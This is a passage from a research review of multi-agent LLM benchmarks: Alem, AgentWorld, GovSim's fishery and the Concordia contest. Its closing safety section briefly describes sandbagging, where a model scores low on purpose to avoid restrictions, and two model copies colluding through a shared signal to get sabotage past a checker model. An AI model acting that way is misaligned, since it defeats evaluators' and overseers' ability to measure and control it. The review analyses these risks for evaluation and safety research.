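The human players completed only one session per setting, so the results don't show how much human scores vary, and they knew the game well. They also shared a keyboard, took turns choosing and could talk throughout. Each could presumably see the others' views and hear their choices before the game advanced, which removes much of the difficulty of choosing simultaneously, a problem agents also had in DPBench. Even so, their coordination score on Hard was barely higher than Gemini's, and their lead came almost entirely from ordinary tasks.

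### Messages, notes and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the harness for two of the models, again on Hard:

| Version | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: base | Gemma 4 31B: coordination | Gemma 4 31B: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

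Without messages, both models lost more than half of their coordination score, while their base scores changed much less. Most messages announced plans or gave instructions, and fewer than 2% contained a question. Tessera and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash label a sample of the messages. It labelled 36% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's messages and 22% of Gemma's as dealing with timing, which could be one reason why Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at tasks that require acting in the same step. No human checked the labels, and Gemini 3 Flash belongs to the same model family as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

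Even Gemini's messages weren't always clear. In one, Agent 0 proposes cutting a three-agent tree, says it will take the west side, and then sends "Agent 0" to the north side. Unless the printed label is wrong, Gemini mixed up the names and gave Agent 1 no position.

The evidence on private notes is weaker. Gemini's coordination score fell by 4.4 points without them, but with so few episodes this could be chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) had the same problem. It compared no information sharing with two ways for agents to share information, and could not detect any effect because only 8 to 17 pairs of runs were informative.

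If the drop is real, the content of the notes may explain it. About 69% of Gemini's notes contained a multi-step plan, compared with 33% of Gemma's. Gemma mostly wrote down positions and health, which the next observation would show anyway.

Reasoning was the only component whose removal lowered both scores for both models. But reasoning also affects communication. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini wrote messages averaging 53 characters, down from 132, so part of its loss may come from poorer messages. Gemma without reasoning wrote longer notes with more planning in them, but this didn't make up for the loss.

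### Mixed teams

Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams on Hard. They compared each team's scores with the average scores of its three models when each played with copies of itself. All six teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 points on average. Five scored higher on base tasks, and the total score hardly changed.

Roles also affected coordination. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% after all three models changed roles and Gemini became the miner. The same models averaged 11.9% in teams made up of copies of a single model.

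Mixed teams should do somewhat worse than this average even if the models understand each other perfectly. Suppose a task needs three agents, and each does its part with probability $p_i$. A team of copies succeeds with probability $s_i = p_i^3$, while a mixed team succeeds with probability

$$p_1 p_2 p_3 = \sqrt[3]{s_1 s_2 s_3}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the three teams' success rates, which is never higher than their ordinary average. If we treat the coordination scores as rough success rates, the formula predicts 11.4% for Gemini and the two Gemmas. Across the six teams, it accounts for about 0.9 of the 3.3 points. The rest may come from different habits of communicating or planning, as Tessera and colleagues suggest, but the sample is small, with only six teams and overlapping members.

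Mixed teams don't always do badly. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which covers 32 two-player tasks with private information, found that mixed pairs' results were closer to the stronger model's than to the weaker model's. A strong model can lead a conversation, but in Alem it can't act for its teammate.

### Did the model already know the game?

Models may remember recipes from Craftax, the older game that Alem builds on. To see how much the explanations in the prompt matter, Tessera and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B on Hard with three versions:

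| Information in the prompt | Base | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and names of achievements | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| The same, plus a guide to survival, crafting and roles | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus rules and hints for joint tasks (the default) | 7.3% | 8.8% |

Gemma made some progress on ordinary tasks without recipes. It may have learned about Craftax in training or inferred what to do from names such as "Make Wood Pickaxe". The joint tasks are new in Alem, and Gemma completed almost none until the prompt explained them. Prior knowledge could therefore inflate the base score, but it probably adds little to the coordination score.

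Changing the recipes and explaining the new ones in the prompt would test prior knowledge more precisely, because a model that relied on its memory of Craftax would then do worse.

The test also shows that the coordination score mostly measures whether agents can carry out a joint task that the harness has pointed out, and is a weaker measure of whether they would notice the need for one. By default, agents read which targets need teammates, how many must take part and how much time is left. The experiment combined the rules and the hints, so we can't tell which mattered more.

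These results also affect how to interpret Gemma's base score, which was 12.8% alone, 11.4% in a team of three, 10.1% once the team had specialised roles, and 7.3% in full Alem. Tessera and colleagues take the 43% drop from the first score to the last as evidence that teamwork itself adds difficulty. *CooperBench* uses a similar measure called retention, the team's result divided by the solo result, which is 57% for Gemma. A fall from 50% to 30% and one from 80% to 60% are both 20 points, but the first retains 60% of the solo result and the second 75%.

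But Gemma's base score was also 10.1% in full Alem when the prompt left out the joint tasks. It fell to 7.3% only when the prompt included them, and the coordination score rose at the same time. The final drop may therefore have occurred because the agents spent their time on joint tasks, rather than because they interfered with each other.

### Do the tasks make the agents depend on each other?

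A game can have several players and still require little coordination. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained agents on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks, including versions of Overcooked and Hanabi (*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, 2026). Agents needed memory to score well in only 43% of the scenarios. In the others, they could score well by reacting only to what they saw at that moment.

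The measures from that audit use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two agents $i$ and $j$ acting at the same moment, the measure is

$$I(A_t^i;\, A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j),$$

or how much one agent's action reveals about the other's, beyond what their current observations already reveal. Suppose two agents with identical views each go left half the time. If they choose independently, the measure is zero. If they match 90% of the time, seeing one agent's choice reduces the uncertainty about the other's from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, or by 53%. They might match because they agreed on a plan earlier.

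The other measures work in the same way. Tessera and colleagues applied them to trained agents in four versions of the Alem world, using the Easy setting for the full game:

| What helps predict an agent's action? | One agent | Several agents | With roles | Full Alem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own past, beyond what it sees now | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| What a teammate has seen and done, including what it sees now | – | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
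| A teammate's action in the same step | – | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A teammate's past | – | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

All four measures are highest in full Alem, which supports the claim that its tasks create dependence between agents. This dependence isn't necessarily teamwork, since the behavior of two agents is also related if they remember the same monster and both run away from it. The value for simultaneous actions is still small in full Alem, perhaps because the agents rarely completed tasks that required them. The measures also describe how particular trained agents behave, and language models might depend on each other more or less in the same game.

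### Other ways to score coordination

In Alem, the game itself decides whether a joint task succeeded. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, rely more on language models as judges. Their six scenarios range from writing research proposals to building in Minecraft, and they divide each task into $M$ milestones. A language model decides when the team has reached a milestone and which agents contributed. If agent $j$ contributed to $n_j$ milestones, a team of $N$ agents scores

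$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j.$$

This formula penalizes division of labour. If a team of five agents reaches all ten milestones, with one agent working alone on each, it scores 10/50 = 0.2. A team that reaches only two milestones, with all five agents contributing to both, gets the same score.

A judge model also rates the team's communication and planning on a five-point scale, which the results convert to a score out of 100. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination rating of the three Llama models, 75, but a task score of only 0.21. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was rated 54 and scored 6.12. Zhu and colleagues conclude that good coordination can't make up for poor execution. Alternatively, the judge may have given credit for plans and messages that sounded sensible but achieved nothing.

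Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, avoid judges by computing scores from the log of events. Their 897 household tasks cover dividing work, doing things in the right order, sharing a tool and passing objects on. When agents share a knife, for example, the score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{a}\right) \times \min\left(1, \frac{M^*}{L}\right),$$

where $c$ of the $a$ attempts to take the knife collide with another agent's, $L$ is the number of steps used and $M^*$ the number in a reference solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63% of all tasks but followed the rules of coordination in only 47% of episodes, so some of its successes came from illegal shortcuts. Conversely, Cosmos3-Nano, a small model for robots, scored 0.86 for sharing the knife but completed under 2% of those tasks.

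CoCoBench's main results come from a single model that sees every agent's observations and commands the whole team, so they measure planning for a team more than coordination between models. In a smaller test with four models, this central planner completed 48% of tasks, compared with 40% for separate agents that could communicate and 37% for agents that couldn't.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey built around detailed records of who delegated, said and did what, proposes four criteria for multi-agent benchmarks:

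- task success
- how much time the team saves by working in parallel
- the quality of collaboration, such as how few messages are redundant
- the overhead, such as the cost of messages and delegation

Zhang argues that a benchmark should report at least three of these measures to count as a real multi-agent test, because success alone doesn't show whether a team coordinates better or uses more computing power. Most of the benchmarks in the survey report only success. MultiAgentBench also partly covers time saved and collaboration, depending on the task.

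Alem came out after the survey's cut-off date. It would probably fail Zhang's rule, because it measures success and joint work but doesn't report time saved or overhead. Its coordination score is still easier to interpret than MultiAgentBench's. The rule doesn't capture this difference because it checks what a benchmark reports, not how well the benchmark measures it.

### AgentWorld: more agents and more roles

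*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing world. In one of the 100 tasks, miners dig up ore, a smelter turns it into iron bars and smiths make weapons from them. High-level commands handle details such as walking and fighting. Agents act in turn, which avoids the problem of simultaneous choice. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the four main models, completing 52% of the tasks.

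Communication was again important. These are Gemini 3 Flash's results in different setups:

| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Shared plan written by people, no messages | 17.6% |
| No messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Normal team | 52.0% |
| One agent reads all messages and coordinates the team | 60.0% |

All these percentages except the normal team's match whole numbers of successes in 34 or 35 tasks. They probably come from a subset of 35 tasks that Shu and colleagues used for other experiments, on which the normal team completed 54.3%. If so, removing messages reduced completed tasks from 19 to 8, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The coordinator added only two completed tasks, so its benefit is as uncertain as the apparent harm from a shared plan.

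The normal team did much better than the single agent, whereas in the mazes, pairs usually did worse than single agents. This may be partly because a team of ten can take ten actions per round. If the single agent had the same number of rounds, it had far fewer actions, and the comparison doesn't separate good coordination from extra work, the confusion Zhang warns about.

Models that sent more messages didn't always complete more tasks. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and completed 36% of tasks, while Gemini sent 11 and completed 52%. DeepSeek R1-70B sent the fewest, 7.5, and came last with 20%. Shu and colleagues found that the most common errors in Gemini's messages, 38% of the total, were stale or redundant information, such as asking for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. Another 16% involved confusion about who was who, like the apparent mix-up in Alem.

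AgentWorld also has its own coordination measure, causal collaboration effectiveness. A language model works backwards from the action that completed the task and marks every earlier action that made it possible. The score is the share of all actions that the model marks, and a failed task scores zero. A human annotator agreed with the model on 69 of 84 judgements.

Gemini averaged 0.32, and Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its actions contributed to success. But the average is low mainly because failed tasks score zero. In successful tasks, 61% of Gemini's actions contributed. DeepSeek averaged 0.125 with a 20% success rate, which implies about 63% in its successful tasks, though these may have been easier than Gemini's. The score also doesn't require more than one agent to contribute, so it measures wasted effort better than teamwork.

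## Shared resources and mixed motives: GovSim and the Concordia contest

The agents in the mazes and in Alem share a goal, but in other settings an agent can gain by harming its group. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such setting, GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a resource and can ruin it by taking too much. The Concordia contest puts agents with unfamiliar partners in negotiations, strikes and alliances.

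### Five agents and a lake

In GovSim's main scenario, the agents are fishermen on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month goes like this:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once. If the agents want more than the lake contains, the code hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
2. The code announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it.
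3. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximize its own long-run income but leaves out the 12-month limit. Agents that knew the limit would have a reason to empty the lake in the last month.

Let $h$ be the stock at the start of a month and $x$ the total catch. The stock doesn't shrink as long as

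$$2(h - x) \ge h, \quad \text{so} \quad x \le \frac{h}{2}.$$

The five agents can therefore take 50 of the 100 tons each month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each takes 12, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80, and the safe catch falls to 8 each. If the agents keep trying to take 12 each, the lake is empty by the end of the third month, and each has caught 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year.

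The temptation is easiest to see when only one agent is greedy. Suppose it takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The stock again drops to 80, and to get it back to 100, the group must limit itself to 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, while the others catch 16 each and the group's total falls by 10. Overfishing therefore benefits the greedy agent unless the others respond, for example by copying it.

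Piatti and colleagues also use the same mathematics in two other scenarios, one in which shepherds share a pasture and one in which factory owners pollute a river.

### The first results

Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model. The table shows how many runs lasted the full 12 months. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

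| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| All other models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4-turbo always preserved the lake, but it ruined the pasture within two months every time. A general willingness to share can't explain that difference, because the incentives were identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture is harder because agents have to track both sheep and grass.

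Most of the weaker models ruined the resource in the first month, before the agents had exchanged any messages, so their scores of zero don't measure how well they negotiate. The scores aren't clear evidence of greed either, since an agent that expects the other four to empty the lake does best by taking what it can.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025) reran the fishery scenario three times per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 preserved the lake for 12 months and GPT-4o-mini emptied it in one month.

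They also tested a reversed version of the game, in which housemates had to remove trash before it made their house unlivable. Nearly all the models succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini and several others that had failed at fishing. Curvo and colleagues see a parallel to loss aversion, the human tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler explanation may be that some models tend to name large numbers. The cooperative choice is a small number in the fishery but presumably a large one in the house, so a model with this tendency would fail at fishing and do well at cleaning whether or not it was inclined to cooperate.

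### Silence, a moral question and a greedy newcomer

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four best models, they found that agents overused the resource 22% more, and they concluded that communication is critical. But the resource lasted only about a month less on average, which could be chance, and the effect varied greatly. GPT-4o still preserved the lake in every run, but its river lasted 2.4 months instead of 9.2. Qwen-110B's lake lasted longer without discussions.

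When the agents could talk, they mostly negotiated limits and shared information. GPT-4-turbo sorted their remarks into categories and labeled only about 1% as excuses or punishments. The rules gave agents no way to fine or exclude anyone, so an agent could punish another only by complaining or changing its own catch.

In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues used a test from moral philosophy that they call universalization, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku went from no successful runs to five out of five. Curvo and colleagues found the same jump for GPT-4o-mini.

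The added sentence also contains the safe catch, which the agents otherwise had to work out, so what looks like moral reasoning may partly be the effect of having that number. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some agents only the safe catch and others only the question "What if everybody did that?"

The last experiment tested whether a cooperative group could withstand a selfish member. Four copies of GPT-4o played for three months, and then a newcomer joined that had been prompted to care only about making money, not about whether any fish were left. Across the three scenarios, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, or from eight runs to five, which could easily be due to chance.

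The average combines very different results, since all five fishing communities survived the newcomer but no pasture or river did. In one fishing run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The river typically collapsed almost as soon as the newcomer arrived.

The fishery result is weaker evidence of robust cooperation than it seems, because Piatti and colleagues also changed the prompt of the original four agents to describe them as locals who care about their village and its people. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the newcomer's effect.

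Curvo and colleagues tried a less extreme mixture, in which one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four copies of DeepSeek-V3. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first but reduced its catch after the others explained the problem, and the fish stock survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in one of three runs. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed in the first month, before the others could explain the problem.

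### Newer models

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery with eight models from 2025 and 2026. An important new rule is that each agent needs 7 tons per round. An agent that catches less must use its savings, and it drops out for good if these run out. Five agents need 35 tons, well below the 50 that a full lake can supply. These are the results for five runs per model:

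| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Of these, runs in which nobody starved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The new rule makes these results hard to compare with the original ones, but small models clearly no longer fail routinely. GPT-5.4 Mini had a perfect record, though its groups caught only 70% of what the lake could sustain, exactly the 35 tons they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted fewer than three rounds on average.

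Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way. It never overfished, but on average more than three of its five agents starved, even though the lake could have fed them all. A score based only on whether the lake survived would have ranked this model first.

Rehm then let agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. With laws, the number of runs without starvation rose from 21 to 30 out of 40. The increase is suggestive but no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) also found that institutions can help, as groups did best when they elected a leader's policy. They mostly elected agents that aimed to maximize the group's reward.

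In a harsher version, the lake gradually shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a round. Laws alone hardly helped, with one success in 40 runs. When the models could reason at length, 11 runs succeeded. Rehm points out that in other studies, by contrast, stronger reasoning made models less cooperative.

But in all 11 successes, the agents had removed some of their members from the game, and Rehm's main score counts only starvation as a failure. Groups that started with 100 tons in a common treasury also succeeded 11 times, and ten of those groups kept all five members. The two conditions therefore have the same score, although most people would find the second outcome much better.

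### The Concordia contest

Success is harder to calculate in the 2024 Concordia contest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes entries from 25 teams. The teams wrote only the harness, and a single small model, Gemma 2 9B, produced the text for every agent, so the contest compared harnesses rather than models.

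Agents write what they want to do in plain English, and a program called the Game Master decides what happens. There are five settings:

| Setting | Situation |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends prefer different pubs but want to end up together, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | A strike raises wages if enough workers join, but those who keep working still get paid |
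| State Formation | Two villages need an alliance against raiders, and their elders must also satisfy their own villagers |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt |

The final round used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with unfamiliar partners written by the organisers. Some partners were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. In "resident" scenarios, most of the players were copies of the team's agent. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others.

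A language model assigned each player a payoff based on the outcome. To make scenarios comparable, Smith and colleagues rescaled each payoff $s$ to

$$\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest payoffs theoretically possible in that scenario. The average was 0.426. For the ranking, they used Elo ratings. An agent's score is thus its own payoff, and it measures cooperation only insofar as the scenarios reward cooperation. Smith and colleagues designed most of them to do so.

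The entries' ratings differed modestly, ranging from 1412 to 1588, so the best agent would be expected to beat the worst about 73% of the time. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

The five best entries and the baseline then played each other. The winner, which had been fourth in the previous round, was designed to look for common ground between the other agents while still considering its own expected profit. The previous leader, MegaMind, chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. It came last by Elo, though three other ranking methods put it fourth of six. Doing well with the organisers' partners evidently didn't guarantee doing well with other teams' agents.

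Two teams tried to exploit the resident scenarios by having their agents recognise copies of themselves and treat them differently. This could raise a score without making an agent better at working with strangers. The tactic didn't help much, as the teams finished 20th and 23rd of 26.

### Where persuasion and enforcement failed

Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each setting with the abilities they expected it to require. Agents scored between 10 and 20 percentage points lower where a setting required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour means recognising uncooperative actions and responding with suitable sanctions. In the strike, for example, workers must persuade each other to give up their wages and must put pressure on anyone who keeps working.

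A statistical model of each agent's strengths gave a similar result. The best agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion, and the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior.

These results need caution because the labels overlap heavily with the settings. Every setting except Haggling has the persuasion label, so the apparent effect of persuasion may partly reflect whatever else makes haggling easier. Only Pub Coordination has the coordination label, and only Reality Show has the conventions label. With five settings, a regression can't reliably separate the effect of a missing ability from that of a demanding payoff scale. A better test would keep the setting the same and vary only the need for persuasion, for instance by starting some strikes with enough workers already willing to join.

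Some failures also had little to do with cooperation. Gemma 2 9B sometimes produced meaningless output, and participants found that agents often said one thing and did another. Several teams' agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios. Newer models would probably do better, but the contest can't show by how much.

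### Care, arithmetic or obedience?

A group that preserves its lake may care about its members, or it may simply have done the arithmetic. It may also just be following its prompt. Piatti and colleagues tested the arithmetic separately, with 150 questions per skill. Here are some of the results for the fishery:

| Model | Predicts next month's stock | Calculates the safe catch | Chooses a safe catch | Successful runs |
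|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 53% | 5 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 98% | 35% | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen-110B | 78% | 94% | 45% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 61% | 1% | 0 of 5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 100% | 4% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 9% | 0% | 0 of 5 |

Claude 3 Haiku could hardly ever calculate the safe catch, so its failure can be explained without greed. Llama-3-70B always calculated the safe catch correctly when asked, but rarely chose it. In the fishery, this may be because it predicted the fish stock poorly. In the pasture, however, it never chose a safe number of sheep, even though it predicted the amount of grass correctly 76% of the time and calculated the safe number correctly 97% of the time.

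Across all the models and scenarios, the share of safe choices explains 92% of the variation in survival time. The question is almost the same as the one agents answer in the game, so this result is less informative than it sounds. Skill at calculating the safe catch explains 76%, but general ability could account for that link, since stronger models are likely to be better at both arithmetic and negotiation.

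Agents' behavior also depends on how they follow instructions. Agents in the original game are told to maximize long-run income, so a selfish agent that follows this instruction has good reason to protect the lake. In Rehm's experiments, adding a single sentence to the instructions greatly changed how agents voted on a law that would remove them from the group when the lake could no longer feed everyone. Agents approved their own removal 34% of the time without any extra instruction, 91% of the time when reminded of their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when advised to act in their own interest. In each case, agents expressed ethical concern in more than 90% of ballots, so that concern alone predicted little about the vote.

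Even the way a law was presented strongly affected whether agents passed it. Agents passed a removal law 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim, but 55% of the time when the ballot named nobody and the removal would happen later. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they understood what they were voting for.

Like other scores in mixed-motive games, a survival rate reflects both willingness to cooperate and skill at cooperating. Researchers could start to separate the two by giving one agent the whole lake. If it still empties the lake, the problem is foresight, because it has no one else to take fish from. If it manages the lake well alone but overfishes in a group, it may be greedy, or it may expect the others to be. Asking it to predict the others' catches before it chooses its own would help distinguish these explanations.

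A test of whether agents care about others would have to remove the selfish reason for restraint. The prompt could tell the agents that they will leave after this month and that another group will then depend on the lake. An agent that only wants income should take as much as it can, while one that cares about the next group should leave it enough fish. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with differently worded goals, because restraint that disappears when one sentence changes doesn't reliably predict what the model would do elsewhere.

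## What the cases share, and what they can show about safety

Most of the benchmarks so far measure how well agents reach a goal. Few measure how agents treat others when they have a choice, although many safety claims depend on that. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | The other agents | Do interests conflict? | What the score counts | Does it separate capability from propensity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
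| LLMArena | Copies or other models | In most games | Skill ratings, wins, rewards | No |
| TextStarCraft II | Scripted opponent | Yes | Wins | No |
| LLM-PySC2 | Copies as teammates, scripted enemy | Not within the team | Wins, losses in battle | No |
| Brood War contests | Other models or fixed bots | Yes | Wins | No |
| DPBench | Copies | No | Deadlocks, meals, fairness | No |
| Maze pairs | A copy or another model | No | Progress to the goal | No, but a solo test separates teamwork from maze skill |
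| Alem | Copies, sometimes other models | No | Ordinary and joint achievements | No, but it scores joint work separately |
| GovSim and Concordia | Copies in GovSim, unfamiliar agents in Concordia | Partly | Survival of the resource, own payoff | Partly, through GovSim's arithmetic tests |

Agents that share a goal, as in the mazes, have nothing to gain by harming each other, and agents in StarCraft are supposed to harm their opponents. Neither kind of game shows what an agent does when it could gain by behaving badly. GovSim does, because an agent can gain by overfishing, but it can harm only the other players.

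### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguish three ways in which a group of AI agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where we don't want them to, for example when competing sellers agree on prices.

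Half of the cases (LLM-PySC2, DPBench, the mazes and Alem) mainly test miscoordination. The StarCraft duels don't test conflict as a failure of cooperation, because the two sides in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating. The cases that do are GovSim, the contest of Smith and colleagues, and LLMArena's negotiation game, Bargain.

None of the eight cases was designed to test collusion. The closest any came was when two Concordia teams tried to have their agents recognise copies of themselves and treat them differently. Researchers have begun to study collusion in other work, such as *Colosseum* (2026), which audits for it in systems whose agents are supposed to cooperate.

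Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely. The cases touch on three of them: private information, problems of trust and commitment, and network effects, such as errors that spread from one agent to the next. LLM-PySC2's agents, which trusted their teammates unconditionally, are an example of the last two. The cases hardly touch the other four:

- training or competition that favours undesirable behaviour
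- feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other
- groups that develop goals or abilities that no single member has
- new kinds of attack on, or by, groups of agents

The cases show only a limited amount about safety, partly because of how the tests work. The models usually don't learn during a test, the teams are small, and nobody attacks them from outside. GovSim's selfish newcomer comes closest to an attacker. A model could therefore do well in all eight cases and still fix prices, or help cause a crash in a market with thousands of agents.

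### Does a low score mean that a model is harmless?

A model that loses nearly every strategy game may still be able to plan a real attack, because the same model may do far better with another harness, as in SC2Arena, or together with a second model, as in JEV-Star.

A more recent benchmark shows how a low score can understate a model's ability. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had four models play Civilization VI, a strategy game in which each player leads a civilisation for up to several hundred turns and can win through science, culture, religion, diplomacy, conquest or total score. (Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a different benchmark, based on Civilization V.) The agent plays against the game's built-in opponents through 76 software tools. It learns only what it asks for, including how close its rivals are to winning.

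The agents won only 3 of 23 games. Judging by the logs, at least some of their mistakes would be easy to prevent. The instructions recommended checking every rival's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the agents did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of their 20 defeats, they didn't check once in the last 20 turns, although a check would have revealed the threat. They also often failed to do what they had just planned. Andrews and colleagues took 142 concrete plans from the agents' diaries and tracked each for the next ten turns. If a half-finished plan counts as half, the three models with enough data carried out 48% to 66% of their plans.

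Andrews and colleagues interpret both patterns as failures to follow guidance rather than a lack of capability, though some of the abandoned plans may have been sensible changes of mind. They suggest that scheduled checks and a list of open commitments might help, but they haven't tested whether these would lead to more wins. A harness with these features might raise the score without any change to the model.

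A model can also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions.

To show that a model can't do something dangerous, testers therefore have to try hard to get it to succeed. They can try several harnesses, train the model on the task and let human experts help it. If it still fails by a wide margin, the low score is evidence that it lacks the ability.

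### Does better coordination make agents safer?

Better coordination would prevent some accidents, such as deadlocks and overwritten files. Whether it makes the world safer depends on what the agents coordinate to do.

In an invented example, two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $4 to make. Each can charge $8 or $10. Ten buyers each value the product at $11 and buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are the same.

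| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $8 | $20 | $20 | $30 |
| A charges $8, B charges $10 | $40 | $0 | $30 |
| Both charge $10 | $30 | $30 | $10 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $10 is the cooperative choice. Together they earn $20 more if both charge $10 than if both charge $8, and the extra $20 comes from the buyers. A benchmark that scored only the sellers would therefore give price-fixing a high score for cooperation.

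The same problem affects some methods for keeping AI systems safe. A company might have one model write code and another check it for sabotage, which works only if the checker doesn't help the writer. Two copies of a model that can settle on a shared signal without talking would do well in a coordination benchmark, but the same ability would help them get sabotage past the check. Hammond and colleagues note that more and more proposals for safer AI involve several agents in this way, and they list collusion as one of the dangers.

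Models already have some ability to coordinate without communicating. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes games in which two players must choose the same option without communicating. Random choices would match half the time, but the models succeeded 85% of the time when shown the payoffs. The order of the options affected the result, so some of this success may come from simple habits, such as choosing the first option. Copies of a model could also use such a habit to collude.

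Good coordination doesn't prevent conflict between the people the agents represent. Two agents can each serve their own side loyally and still end up in a price war or an armed conflict, because the two sides want different things.

### A nuclear strike in Civilization VI

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson (2026) describes a game in which the agent, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, had strong trade, several alliances and a good chance of a diplomatic victory. (The video's file name mentions Claude, and Opus 4.6 is the only Claude model that played in the CivBench paper's games.) The agent had not noticed that French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns, which could win France the game. When it noticed, it tried other countermeasures, which failed, and on turn 305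 it used two nuclear devices to destroy the French city of Toulouse. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

The strike is weak evidence that the model is dangerously aggressive. The rules allow nuclear weapons, many human players use them, and France was a scripted opponent. The agent also launched the strike late, as a last resort. If it had checked on French culture earlier, it might never have faced the choice, so the strike partly reflects poor monitoring.

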